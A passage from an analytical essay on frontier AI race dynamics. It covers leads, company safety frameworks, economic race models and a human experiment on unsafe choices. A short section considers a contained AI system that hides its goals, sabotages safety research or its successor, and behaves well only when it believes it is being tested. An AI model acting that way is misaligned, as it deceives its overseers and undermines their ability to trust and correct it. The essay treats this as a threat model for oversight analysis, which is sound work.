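- Governments restrain the rivals, perhaps at the leader's urging.
- It stops the rivals by sabotage, or by taking power over them.

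They advise the company to save some of its lead for this stage, since a successor that starts level with its rivals has little room to be careful. The last option would also give one company, or its AI system, extraordinary power over everyone else, which many people would consider a catastrophe even if the system were perfectly aligned with the company's wishes.

A contained system can also help gain more time, for example by designing better ways to verify an international agreement or producing evidence of danger that persuades a government to act. A company with a three-month lead might then secure a longer delay that also binds its rivals. Greenblatt and Larsen want companies to look for such opportunities throughout, because they regard Plan A as much safer than their own plan for Plan C.

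### Research from a system nobody trusts

All of this assumes that the contained system does honest work. A system hiding its goals has a reason to do safety research badly, since good research might expose it. It also has a reason to influence its successor, which the company may later trust with far more. Greenblatt and Larsen therefore worry more about sabotage of future models and of safety research than about escape. Restricting a system's access protects less against such sabotage than against escape, because the company has asked for the research and intends to act on it.

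An honest system might still be poor at alignment research. Training works best on tasks whose answers people can check, such as programming. Much alignment research consists of arguments about systems that do not exist yet, and current models are good at producing arguments that look valid but are not. Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to be the bottleneck by the time of the pause. If people have to follow the reasoning before they can rely on it, a more capable system does not speed up the research. The fivefold speed-up is therefore least certain for the research the handover most depends on.

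A company can partly remedy this by asking its systems to rediscover unpublished results, to test whether they are good at hard conceptual work, and by preferring questions that experiments can settle. These checks give the company some idea of how capable its system is, but a system that behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it could pass them and still sabotage the work that matters.

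Defensive work suffers less from this problem because people can test a repair by attacking it, although they also have to check that the system has not slipped in a new flaw. A company that distrusts its system therefore has a reason to use more of a short lead for defence than the roadmap suggests. The results also protect people from rivals' systems without anyone else having to adopt them.

### Whether companies would spend their leads

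The most likely failure is that the company never tries to spend its lead well. All five authors who gave odds for AI 2040 think racing is more likely than Plan C. Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to keep improving their systems past the point where they should pause. Staff would then lose track of what the systems were doing, and control would pass to AI without anyone deciding that it should. Even if a company follows their plan, they think a misaligned takeover is arguably the most likely outcome.

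Even OpenAI's two-week training pause in August did not come close to using up most of a lead. A company may also not know how large its lead is, because rivals keep some of their capabilities secret. A company that could be two months ahead or eight will be under pressure to assume two. A commenter on Shlegeris (2025), *Ten people on the inside*, suggests that companies need a way to prove they are ahead without revealing anything that would help others catch up.

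The post is about what employees can do without the company's support. Shlegeris imagines a developer that pays lip service to AI risk but employs ten people who are seriously worried about misalignment. Careful plans often assume that the developer wants, for example, less than a 1% chance of its AI escaping in the first year of use. These ten have to keep their demands small enough that the company finds it easier to put up with them than to fire them. Their measures must use few resources, perhaps 3% of the company's computing power, and must not get in other people's way. They can collect evidence of danger, make an escape less likely and do some alignment research.

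Commenters thought this too hopeful. One, drawing on his experience at Google, argued that almost anything useful disrupts other people's work, though he thought reviewing the company's internal use of AI after the fact might be manageable. He also thought 0.3% of the computing power more realistic than 3%, since ten people in a company with a thousand researchers might expect 1%, and the company would value their work less than the rest. But he agreed that a team could do useful safety work with 0.3%. What ten people achieve probably depends more on how well they persuade their colleagues than on their computing power.

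### Methods that rivals ignore

A leader that spends its lead well and finds a method that works still has to persuade the others to use it. In the earlier example with hazards, three rivals match the leader's contained system at month 3, and each then adds a 5% monthly hazard. Suppose the leader has by then found a method that lowers a rival's hazard to 1%, and offers it to all three.

| Rivals that adopt the method | Chance of catastrophe over the year |
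|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| One | 67% |
| Two | 53% |
| All three | 32% |

The third adoption lowers the chance by about 21 percentage points, twice as much as the first. The last company to adopt a safety method is likely to be the one that cares least about safety, so the method must not slow companies down much. Greenblatt and Larsen expect competitors who are racing hard to reject any method that does, and to lose control of their systems as a result. The leader would then have to rely on staying ahead, on regulation or on sabotage.

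Cost also affects what the leader should work on. Containment is hard to share, because each developer has to build its own and keep paying for it. A training method that produced a trustworthy model at little extra expense would spread more easily, as would a measure that improved the product, such as one that caught errors customers complain about. A more thorough method that doubled the cost of development might work better on the leader's own system but do almost nothing to reduce the danger from competitors' systems.

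Shlegeris's advice for when some developers are careless depends on who is ahead. If several companies are equally advanced, the worried staff at a careless one should concentrate on preventing a disaster there and leave research that benefits everyone to the more responsible companies. If the careless company is clearly ahead, the responsible companies should perhaps prioritize research that it can adopt over reducing the risks from their own systems. A company in second place can therefore do valuable work without a lead, provided that someone inside the leading company wants the results and can use them.

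Greenblatt and Larsen go further, suggesting that a responsible leader could stop improving its systems, let others overtake it, put all its resources into safety and offer the results to whichever company ended up in front. Because the leader would give up so much, its decision would also be a credible warning to governments and competitors. They doubt that any chief executive would agree to this. They also note that competitors might fail to implement the methods, though they warn that companies could find this convenient to believe. The plan would also leave the most capable system in the world with a company that had chosen not to stop.

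## The view that restraint by careful developers alone makes things worse

On this view, if a careful leader delays or steps aside while its competitors continue, a less careful company may take its place, and the world may then be in more danger than if the leader had kept going.

Anthropic makes this argument in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It expects that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others kept training and deploying systems with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The July 2026 version adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

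### What companies promise if a competitor is careless

Since 2023, Anthropic has twice changed its reason for possibly relaxing its safeguards. According to GovAI, under the original policy the company might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it.

The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much wider. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. This reasoning implies that Anthropic's restraint would achieve little. A complete rewrite in February 2026 added the stronger claim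 that restraint could leave the world less safe.

Before the rewrite, Anthropic promised strong future safeguards but could lower them if competitors lagged. Now it promises less, but will delay development and deployment in two situations. First, if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. The bar for "highly capable" is very high, roughly a model that could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

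Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic might still pause, and it clarified in April that it remains free to do so whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026). If it goes ahead partly because other developers' systems would pose much of the risk anyway, it has to explain how its safeguards compare with theirs, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external oversight body, must both approve.

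OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a more explicit clause, which the company listed among the changes in that version. It applies if another developer builds or releases a system with capabilities that OpenAI classes as High or Critical, without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it could lower its own requirements in that area of capability, but only if:

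- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to show this.

OpenAI (2026) still called this framework its foundation in May 2026. By August the company was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

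Google DeepMind, which published its first framework in May 2024, takes competitors into account in its ordinary risk assessments. In the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company writes that some safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. When assessing misuse, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If a rival's model is equally capable and poorly protected, Google DeepMind probably adds little risk by releasing its own. It may also accept security for its model weights that only matches what others apply to similar models.

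Google DeepMind's list of factors for judging its deployment safeguards against misalignment includes how well the safeguards work, how the model tends to behave and how serious related incidents have been. Unlike the list for misuse, it does not include what competitors do. The lists are only examples, but the difference makes sense. A criminal refused by one chatbot can turn to another, so the refusal may prevent little, whereas each escape by a misaligned system can do further harm. Careless competitors therefore reduce the value of containment less than they reduce the value of protection against misuse.

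Anthropic treats containment similarly. For systems capable of serious sabotage, it recommends that every frontier developer restrict and monitor internal use, review the code its models write and keep sensitive work in separate compartments. It expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it. The reason it gives at that point is that models may learn to detect and manipulate tests, not that competitors may be careless.

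### The race to the top

A careful company that falls behind may also lose influence over the others. In his November essay, Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which market pressure spreads good practice instead of eroding it. Hiring is his main example, as noted earlier, but customers and journalists sometimes apply the same pressure. Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. Amodei wants Anthropic to make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist. He stresses that by a "Race to the Top" he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

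Amodei thinks a company can influence its competitors to some extent from behind, but more strongly from the front. He also admits that being ahead accelerates the field. A leader that releases a stronger model gives its competitors a target to chase and outputs to distil, so they may reach dangerous capabilities sooner. If the whole field gets there three months earlier, the leader's good influence has to make up for everyone having three months less to prepare. Amodei believes Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. But nobody can observe how the field would have developed without Anthropic.

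The safety frameworks are some of the better evidence that practices spread. GovAI counts 11 companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's after 2023, and notes that these frameworks were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. But looser promises may spread the same way. OpenAI published its competitor clause six months after Anthropic had widened its own. The timing does not prove that one inspired the other, but GovAI worried in early 2026 that other companies would use Anthropic's dropped pause commitment as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

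### When restraint backfires

In the hazard model used earlier, one developer's restraint could not make things worse, because it left the rivals' hazards unchanged. Restraint can raise the total hazard only if it matters which developer leads. It might matter because the most capable system is by far the most dangerous, or because the leader influences how careful the other developers are.

Take the extreme case in which all the danger comes from whichever company leads. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe if the careful company leads without some restriction, and *s* the amount by which the restriction would lower that chance. Let *c* be the chance of catastrophe if a rival leads instead. The careful company would keep its lead without the restriction, but with it has a probability *q* of losing the lead to the rival. The risk with the restriction is then

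(1 − *q*)(*a* − *s*) + *qc*,

which is greater than *a* only if

*q*(*c* − *a* + *s*) > *s*.

The term in brackets is how much more dangerous the rival would be than the careful company with its restriction in place. If the restriction is certain to make the careful company lose its lead, it backfires whenever that difference is larger than *s*, the amount of risk it was meant to remove. If the company always keeps its lead, the restriction cannot backfire in this model.

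Suppose the restriction would reduce the careful company's chance of catastrophe from 20% to 12%. The restriction would still do more harm than good if it were likely enough to make the company lose its lead, and the table shows how likely that would have to be.

| Chance of catastrophe if the rival leads | Restriction backfires if its chance of costing the lead exceeds |
|---|---|
| 20% or less | never |
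| 25% | 62% |
| 40% | 29% |
| 60% | 17% |

A restriction that probably makes a developer lose its lead can therefore still be worthwhile if the next company is only slightly less careful. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make different promises in their frameworks, but it is far from obvious that a change of leader among the three would double the danger.

The gap may be larger if the new leader is abroad. Amodei rejects a halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Rivals abroad might carry on, which is a serious objection to a long national pause. It applies less directly to one American company, which would probably lose its place to another American company well before a Chinese one caught up. A Chinese lead might also be dangerous because of how the Chinese government used its AI, even if the system was perfectly aligned, so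 the comparison has to include more than the risk of losing control.

The other quantity in the condition, *q*, depends on how much the restriction slows the company down. If rivals continue at full speed and the company progresses a fraction *f* more slowly than they do, its lead of *L* months lasts *L*/*f* months. A three-month lead would last three months under a complete halt, 15 months under a 20% slowdown, and five years under a 5% slowdown.

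Much of present-day containment is at the low end of this range. Even if OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead slowed its research by the full 20%, the company could keep a three-month lead for over a year, and the true slowdown is probably smaller because training needs computing power too. Anthropic expected the security standard it now applies to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its employees. Some of this work may also protect the lead by making theft harder.

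The argument largely doesn't apply to containment that barely slows a developer, but stronger containment may slow developers significantly. For models that could fully automate the work of its AI researchers, Google DeepMind recommends a much higher level of security. It says this security may substantially hinder innovation and that the whole field would need to adopt it. Restricting such models would also hold back research more than restricting current ones does. Today a developer can cut a model off from the internet and let people do the work that needs it. Once AI does most of the research, limiting what the model can do limits how fast the company advances, so containment becomes more like a slowdown.

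### An argument that every developer can use

A developer can justify keeping its lead just by believing that its competitors are less careful, and several developers can believe this about each other at once. Each then has a reason to race and can point to the others' racing as proof that it was right.

The version about small additions to the risk is especially easy to misuse. Suppose four developers have equally capable systems and the same monthly hazards as before, 5% uncontained and 1% contained. One is careless from the start, which makes the chance of catastrophe over a year 62%. The other three then drop their containment one after another, each arguing that the risk is already high, and the chance rises to 76%, then 85%, then 91%. The last company can truthfully say it added less than six percentage points, while the first of the three added nearly 15. Yet each of the three did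 the same damage, because each cut the remaining chance of avoiding a catastrophe by 38%.

OpenAI's clause, which drew criticism within a day of its publication (Fortune, 2025), provides some protection against this. A company that must stay more protective than the careless developer cannot lower its safeguards to that developer's level, but it can lower them to just above it, and others with the same clause could follow. OpenAI's condition that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase is stricter, but a company can most easily claim to meet it when the risk is already very high.

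The argument also tends to benefit whoever makes it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that the proposals in Amodei's September essay all benefit Anthropic, which Karpf considers to be winning the race, and that the company can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition. Nor is he reassured by outside evaluators. He argues that banks accept embedded supervisors because governments require them to, and that without government power behind them, evaluators working inside an AI company would either take jobs there or be outmatched by its staff.

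Anthropic's interest in staying ahead is a reason to distrust its estimates, though it does not make its argument wrong. The company judges for itself how much a restriction would slow it, whether it would lose its lead, and how careless its competitors are. Outsiders can check little of this, and a company that wants to continue development could skew all three judgements in favour of continuing. GovAI saw this problem in Anthropic's earlier exception, which would have given the company an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot.

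Someone who thinks restraint fails only because it is one-sided should want a common rule, even if it means losing their lead. GovAI made a similar point in early 2026, when it judged that Anthropic was doing less to obtain stronger regulation than the company's own reasoning required. Since then, Amodei has proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would also limit how fast companies may let AI improve itself. Karpf complains that Anthropic wants the government to impose practices the company already follows, but that complaint would be harder to apply to a limit on self-improvement that slowed Anthropic as much as its competitors.

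## What models and experiments say about restraint by one developer

How much a common rule would add depends on how competitors respond when one developer slows down without it. The hazard calculations so far assumed that they do not respond. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead models how profit-seeking companies would respond. In this model, competitors slow down somewhat if one developer almost stops, and that developer's restraint achieves about a quarter of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound everyone.

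### Three developers in a level race

Gan's race begins when AI systems can automate machine learning engineering and ends when they surpass human scientists in every field. Three developers start level. Each picks a fixed share of its computing power for research that makes its AI more capable, spends another 5% on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. With 50% going to capability research, the race takes 18 months. Halving that share delays a developer by only about four months, because extra computing power brings diminishing returns and total computing power doubles every six months.

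Each month with a capable system in use adds some hazard, and each step up to a more capable system adds more. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. Slowing down gives safety research more time before the most dangerous stages, but it also means spending more months at each stage. The chance of catastrophe over the whole race is 75% at full speed, with three quarters of the hazard falling in the last three months.

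A catastrophe at any of the three companies ruins them all. Without one, each company keeps a business of a certain value, and one of them also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning the prize. A company a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

### The price of another month

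Let *V* be the cumulative hazard avoided if every developer delayed by one month. One developer runs one of the *N* systems, so its own one-month delay avoids only *V*/*N*.

The delay costs it two things. Its payoff arrives a month later, which reduces the payoff's value by a fraction *r*, the monthly discount rate. Its odds of winning the prize also get worse. Gan uses κ for how much a head start matters: each month ahead of a rival multiplies a developer's odds against that rival by *e*^κ. He uses π for the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. In a level race, a month's delay then costs a developer a fraction κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* of its expected payoff. It accepts the delay only if *V*/*N* is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying through by *N* gives

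*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Under a common rule, all the developers delay together. They save the whole of *V*, each waits a month longer for its payoff, and nobody's odds change. The condition is then only

*V* ≥ *r*.

Gan sets *r* at 0.25% a month, π at one half and κ at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. With three developers, *Nr* is 0.75% and the prize adds 7.5%. A racing developer therefore refuses a month's delay unless *V* is at least 8.3%, while a common rule requires only 0.25%. For example, a racing developer would refuse its part in a delay that cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 73%, even though it would lose everything in a catastrophe.

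Without a common rule, the developers in Gan's model spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. The common rule that is best for them cuts this to 0.06%, which lengthens the race to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6%. Capability research nearly stops under this rule, and AI still advances mainly because computing power keeps doubling. Under a milder rule that could delay the end of the race by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

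The developers move fast because they are competing for the prize and because each ignores most of the danger it creates, since two thirds of the loss falls on its rivals. Changing either condition alone would slow them greatly. If a lottery decided who won the prize, they would cut research to 0.33% and the risk would fall to 12%. If they still competed for the prize but took full account of the danger from their own research, they would choose 3.1% and the risk would be 33%.

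### When one developer slows down alone

Gan then holds one developer to a lower research share and lets the other two choose their best response.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe, one developer restrained | Chance of catastrophe, common rule | Share of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
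| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In Gan's model, a developer that all but stops its capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. The formula averages the hazards of the three developers, and it gives 61% if the rivals stay at 50%. The developer's own restraint therefore accounts for about 14 of the 18 percentage points, and the rivals' response for the other four.

The same formula gives the result for responses that Gan does not consider. In every row of the next table, one developer has cut its research to 0.06%.

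| What the two rivals do | Their research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Race as fast as the model allows | 95% | 68% |
| Carry on as before | 50% | 61% |
| Slow down as Gan predicts | 35% | 57% |
| Slow down much further | 10% | 40% |
| Match the restrained developer | 0.06% | 6% |

In the model, the world is safer if one developer slows down than if none does, even if its rivals race as fast as they can. This result follows almost directly from the assumption that each developer contributes a third of the hazard, whoever is ahead. The model therefore cannot represent the possibility that a careless company in the lead would be far more dangerous than a careful one.

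Whether rivals slow down or speed up in response is less certain than the first table suggests. When one developer slows down, its rivals become more likely to win the prize, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe. But extra speed may also improve their chances by more than it did before. Gan shows that, for small slowdowns, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the business each company keeps anyway, where *N* is the number of developers, and speed up if it is worth less. With three developers the threshold is three times, which is the value he assumes, so rivals don't respond to a small slowdown. With five developers it is 15 times, so rivals are more likely to speed up when there are more developers.

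The gap between racing and a common rule is smaller when the danger is lower. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A racing developer then requires a saving of 1.7% a month, about seven times the saving required under the common rule, and the rule reduces the risk to 3.8%. He doesn't report a case at this level in which only one developer holds back, but his formula implies that a near-halt by one developer would reduce the risk from 25% to about 18.5% if its rivals carried on as before. That is just under a third of the reduction under the common rule, compared with a fifth when the risk at full speed is 75% and the rivals do not respond.

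### Containment in place of a slowdown

These developers restrain their speed, not what their systems can access. Containment can be added roughly to Gan's model as a cut in a developer's own hazard that does not slow it down. Suppose one of the three contains its system and so removes four fifths of its hazard, the same proportion as in the earlier example. Its rivals have no reason to respond, because neither their odds of winning nor the hazard from their own research has changed. The chance of catastrophe falls by 11 percentage points, from 75% to 64%, compared with 18 points for the near-halt, but the developer keeps its chance of the prize. If all three contained their systems this well, the chance of catastrophe would be 24%.

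However, a developer that contains its system might then race faster, because each month of delay reduces the risk by less once the system is less dangerous. If all three developers contained their systems and then raced as fast as the model allows, the chance of catastrophe would be about 29% instead of 24%.

Gan finds the same kind of offset when developers put more effort into safety. If each spent 25% of its computing power on safety research instead of 5%, they would raise capability research to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. If safety research became a quarter more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same speed, but they would speed up, so it would fall only to 66%. In the cases where he makes safety research more productive, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. He expects the White House's voluntary accord of September 2026, which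 covers safety controls but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

Copying can also slow the race in Gan's model. If every developer published its capability research immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its research added, so all would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. Distillation falls far short of this, because the copier gets only part of the leader's work, and gets it late. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use whatever the developers published.

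### How far to trust the numbers

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assumed the 50% research share, and then chose κ to reproduce that share. The model therefore explains why companies might race that fast, but does not predict that they will. For races shorter than about 13 months, or a chance of catastrophe below about 12%, no value of κ makes developers settle on a 50% research share. The gap between one-sided restraint and a common rule is more robust than the exact figures because it comes largely from adding up hazards from several companies.

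The model also leaves out leads. Its developers start level and never change their research shares, so none can get ahead and then spend the time gained on safety. Giving one of them a year's head start in the formula for the prize makes it only slightly more willing to wait, lowering the saving it requires from 8.3% to about 7% a month. This small effect follows from Gan's assumptions that another month ahead always improves a developer's odds and that no lead is ever secure.

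The companies in Gan's model care about a catastrophe only because they would lose their business. A company whose leaders also cared about everyone else would accept delays that these companies refuse.

### Whether it helps to know where rivals stand

A lead is much more useful in an older model. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with a probability of one minus the team's safety level. The teams also share a level of enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind if a rival succeeds, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

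If all teams know each other's capability, the most capable team wins and sets its safety level at Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the next team and *e* is the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own precautions so far that winning would no longer be worth the risk. In this model, a leader can therefore take precautions in proportion to its lead and still win, and it can take more if its rivals are less hostile.

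Knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and μ = 2. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both take full precautions under the formulas and there is no risk of disaster. If each knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%, and if each also knows the other's, it is 42%. A team that discovers a rival close behind has a strong reason to take fewer precautions. When enmity is low and capability matters little compared with taking risks, the race can be safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. But at high enmity, a developer that reveals a narrow lead may make the race more dangerous.

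The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, lets two firms change speed whenever they like and react to each other. In this model, knowledge helps. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm passes a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will. In between, it is stable for both firms to race or for both to advance no faster than the threshold rises.

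In one of their examples, the leader is slightly ahead and exactly at the safety threshold, and it considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival would then slow down too, both would be safe from then on. If the rival would keep racing, the leader would earn 0.3396 for each unit of its present profit by slowing down first and 0.3448 by racing immediately, so it races, even though slowing down would reduce its earnings by only about 1.5%. The firms have the same technology and profits in both cases, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. A model like Gan's, which fixes shares for the whole race, cannot capture this.

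Secrecy makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its newest systems for some time, it can speed up unnoticed and build a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint survives only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in a firm could shorten the delay by reporting its progress. In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops cannot start again. When the danger is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does, and if neither can see clearly what the other is doing, each holds out, hoping the other will stop first.

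This does not really contradict Armstrong and colleagues, because the teams in their model learn how close a rival is, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has kept to its restraint. A careful developer might therefore want outsiders to verify its containment or slower pace without publishing exactly how far ahead it is.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful about the effect of one company's example. They model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. As they explain in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a company that convincingly commits to more safety and a slower pace should lead its competitors to slow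 down too, and all of them may be better off.

In this model, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms join the race. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. Giving each firm more resources makes the race safer below that number and more dangerous above it. In Gan's results, the chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of developers, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

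### People playing the race

Companies may not behave like the calculating firms in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behaved when they played such a race for money. The game came from a model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In that model, when unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, a large prize is near, and the risk is between 33% and 78%, unsafe developers win out even though everyone would do better if all were safe.

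The experimenters recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. The main analysis covers 338 people, with an average age of 28. Almost half came from South Africa. Each person played a company racing against one other company, and in every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

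If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won a further 100 points, worth £2, and a tie gave each player 50. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

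Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 each in the 10% group, but only 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Even so, players chose Unsafe 58% of the time from the second round on. The rate was 64% in the 10% group and 56% in each of the others.

The predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The 10% group, which the experimenters added later, did take significantly more risks than the others. The findings about how players reacted to each other are weaker evidence, because the experimenters chose those analyses after the registered ones had failed.

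The clearest of these findings is that players copied each other. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, which at the average level of play is roughly the difference between choosing Unsafe 46% and 67% of the time. Some of this may be because certain pairs took more risks throughout. The registered analysis allows for such differences between pairs, and in it the effect on a player who had just chosen Safe is weaker and narrowly misses statistical significance.

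The claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, has less support. The paper plots players' choices against their position in the race but gives no overall percentage for those who were behind. In one version of the analysis, after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. That result is only just significant (*p* = 0.048), and not significant if the analysis leaves out players' first moves. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimate is reversed, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

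In the game, a rival can beat a player who always chooses Safe by choosing Unsafe just once in nine rounds, winning by half a step. In the 60% group, that one choice carried less than a 7% chance of a setback. When the experimenters compared four simple strategies, always choosing Safe was never stable. In the 90% group, the stable strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move.

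We can't infer from these percentages how often a company would cut corners. The players were risking a few pounds over about 20 minutes, while companies have to consider investors, regulators and their reputations, and involve many people in their decisions. A setback in the game also hurt only one player, so in the 90% group it was safer to stay slightly behind than to win. A company that falls behind does not escape a catastrophe caused by the leader. If a setback had hurt both players, they might have taken more care, or they might have decided that they were in danger whatever they did.

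The experiment suggests that people match a rival's risk-taking even without shareholders pressing them to. It provides less evidence about one-sided restraint, because no player was bound to choose Safe. A player who saw a rival choose Safe could not know whether the rival would do so again.

### Measuring the response

A better experiment would commit one randomly chosen player to Safe for the whole game, tell the rival, and compare the rival's choices with those in pairs where neither player is committed. A setback would cost both players their earnings. Telling only some rivals would test whether a commitment has to be visible to work. Hiding players' progress for a few rounds would test Fudenberg and Koh's prediction about secrecy. Teams of people who run technology companies would be more informative than individuals recruited online, but much harder to find.

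Companies' own behaviour would be better evidence still. Outsiders could estimate how rivals responded to OpenAI's two-week training pause in August if they knew how much computing power each rival had given to capability research before and after it. But the pause was probably too short to reveal much, since Gan's model predicts almost no response to a slight slowdown. Rivals may also slow down because the same evidence worried them, rather than because a competitor slowed down. The best evidence would come from cases where a company lost months for reasons specific to it, such as a failed training run or a delayed data centre.

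The commercial value of a head start should be easier to measure. Companies know how many customers they gain when they release a model a month before a competitor, and how many leave once the competitor catches up. These figures would help estimate κ, on which Gan's results depend heavily. If κ were half as large as he assumes, racing developers would spend only 8% of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe without any rule would be 49%. If it were twice as large, they would race as fast as Gan's model allows, and the chance would be 81%.

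## How large the leads are and how fast they are lost

How much time one developer's containment can gain depends heavily on the developer's lead, and the leads measured so far are short. The leading American developers appear to be within a few months of each other, and the best Chinese models are roughly six to eight months behind the best American ones. The true gaps could be larger or smaller, because outsiders can usually test only the models that companies release.

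### Gaps between released models

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The frontier therefore rose by about 1.5 points a month between those releases. To express a gap in months, one looks up when the leaders first matched the score of the follower's newest model.

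At the end of 2025, the leading American developers were nearly level. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 in December, with overlapping margins of error. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150 in November, a score OpenAI had reached three and a half months earlier. These scores are a year old, and a single release can change the order, as Gemini 3 Pro did when it overtook OpenAI's models.

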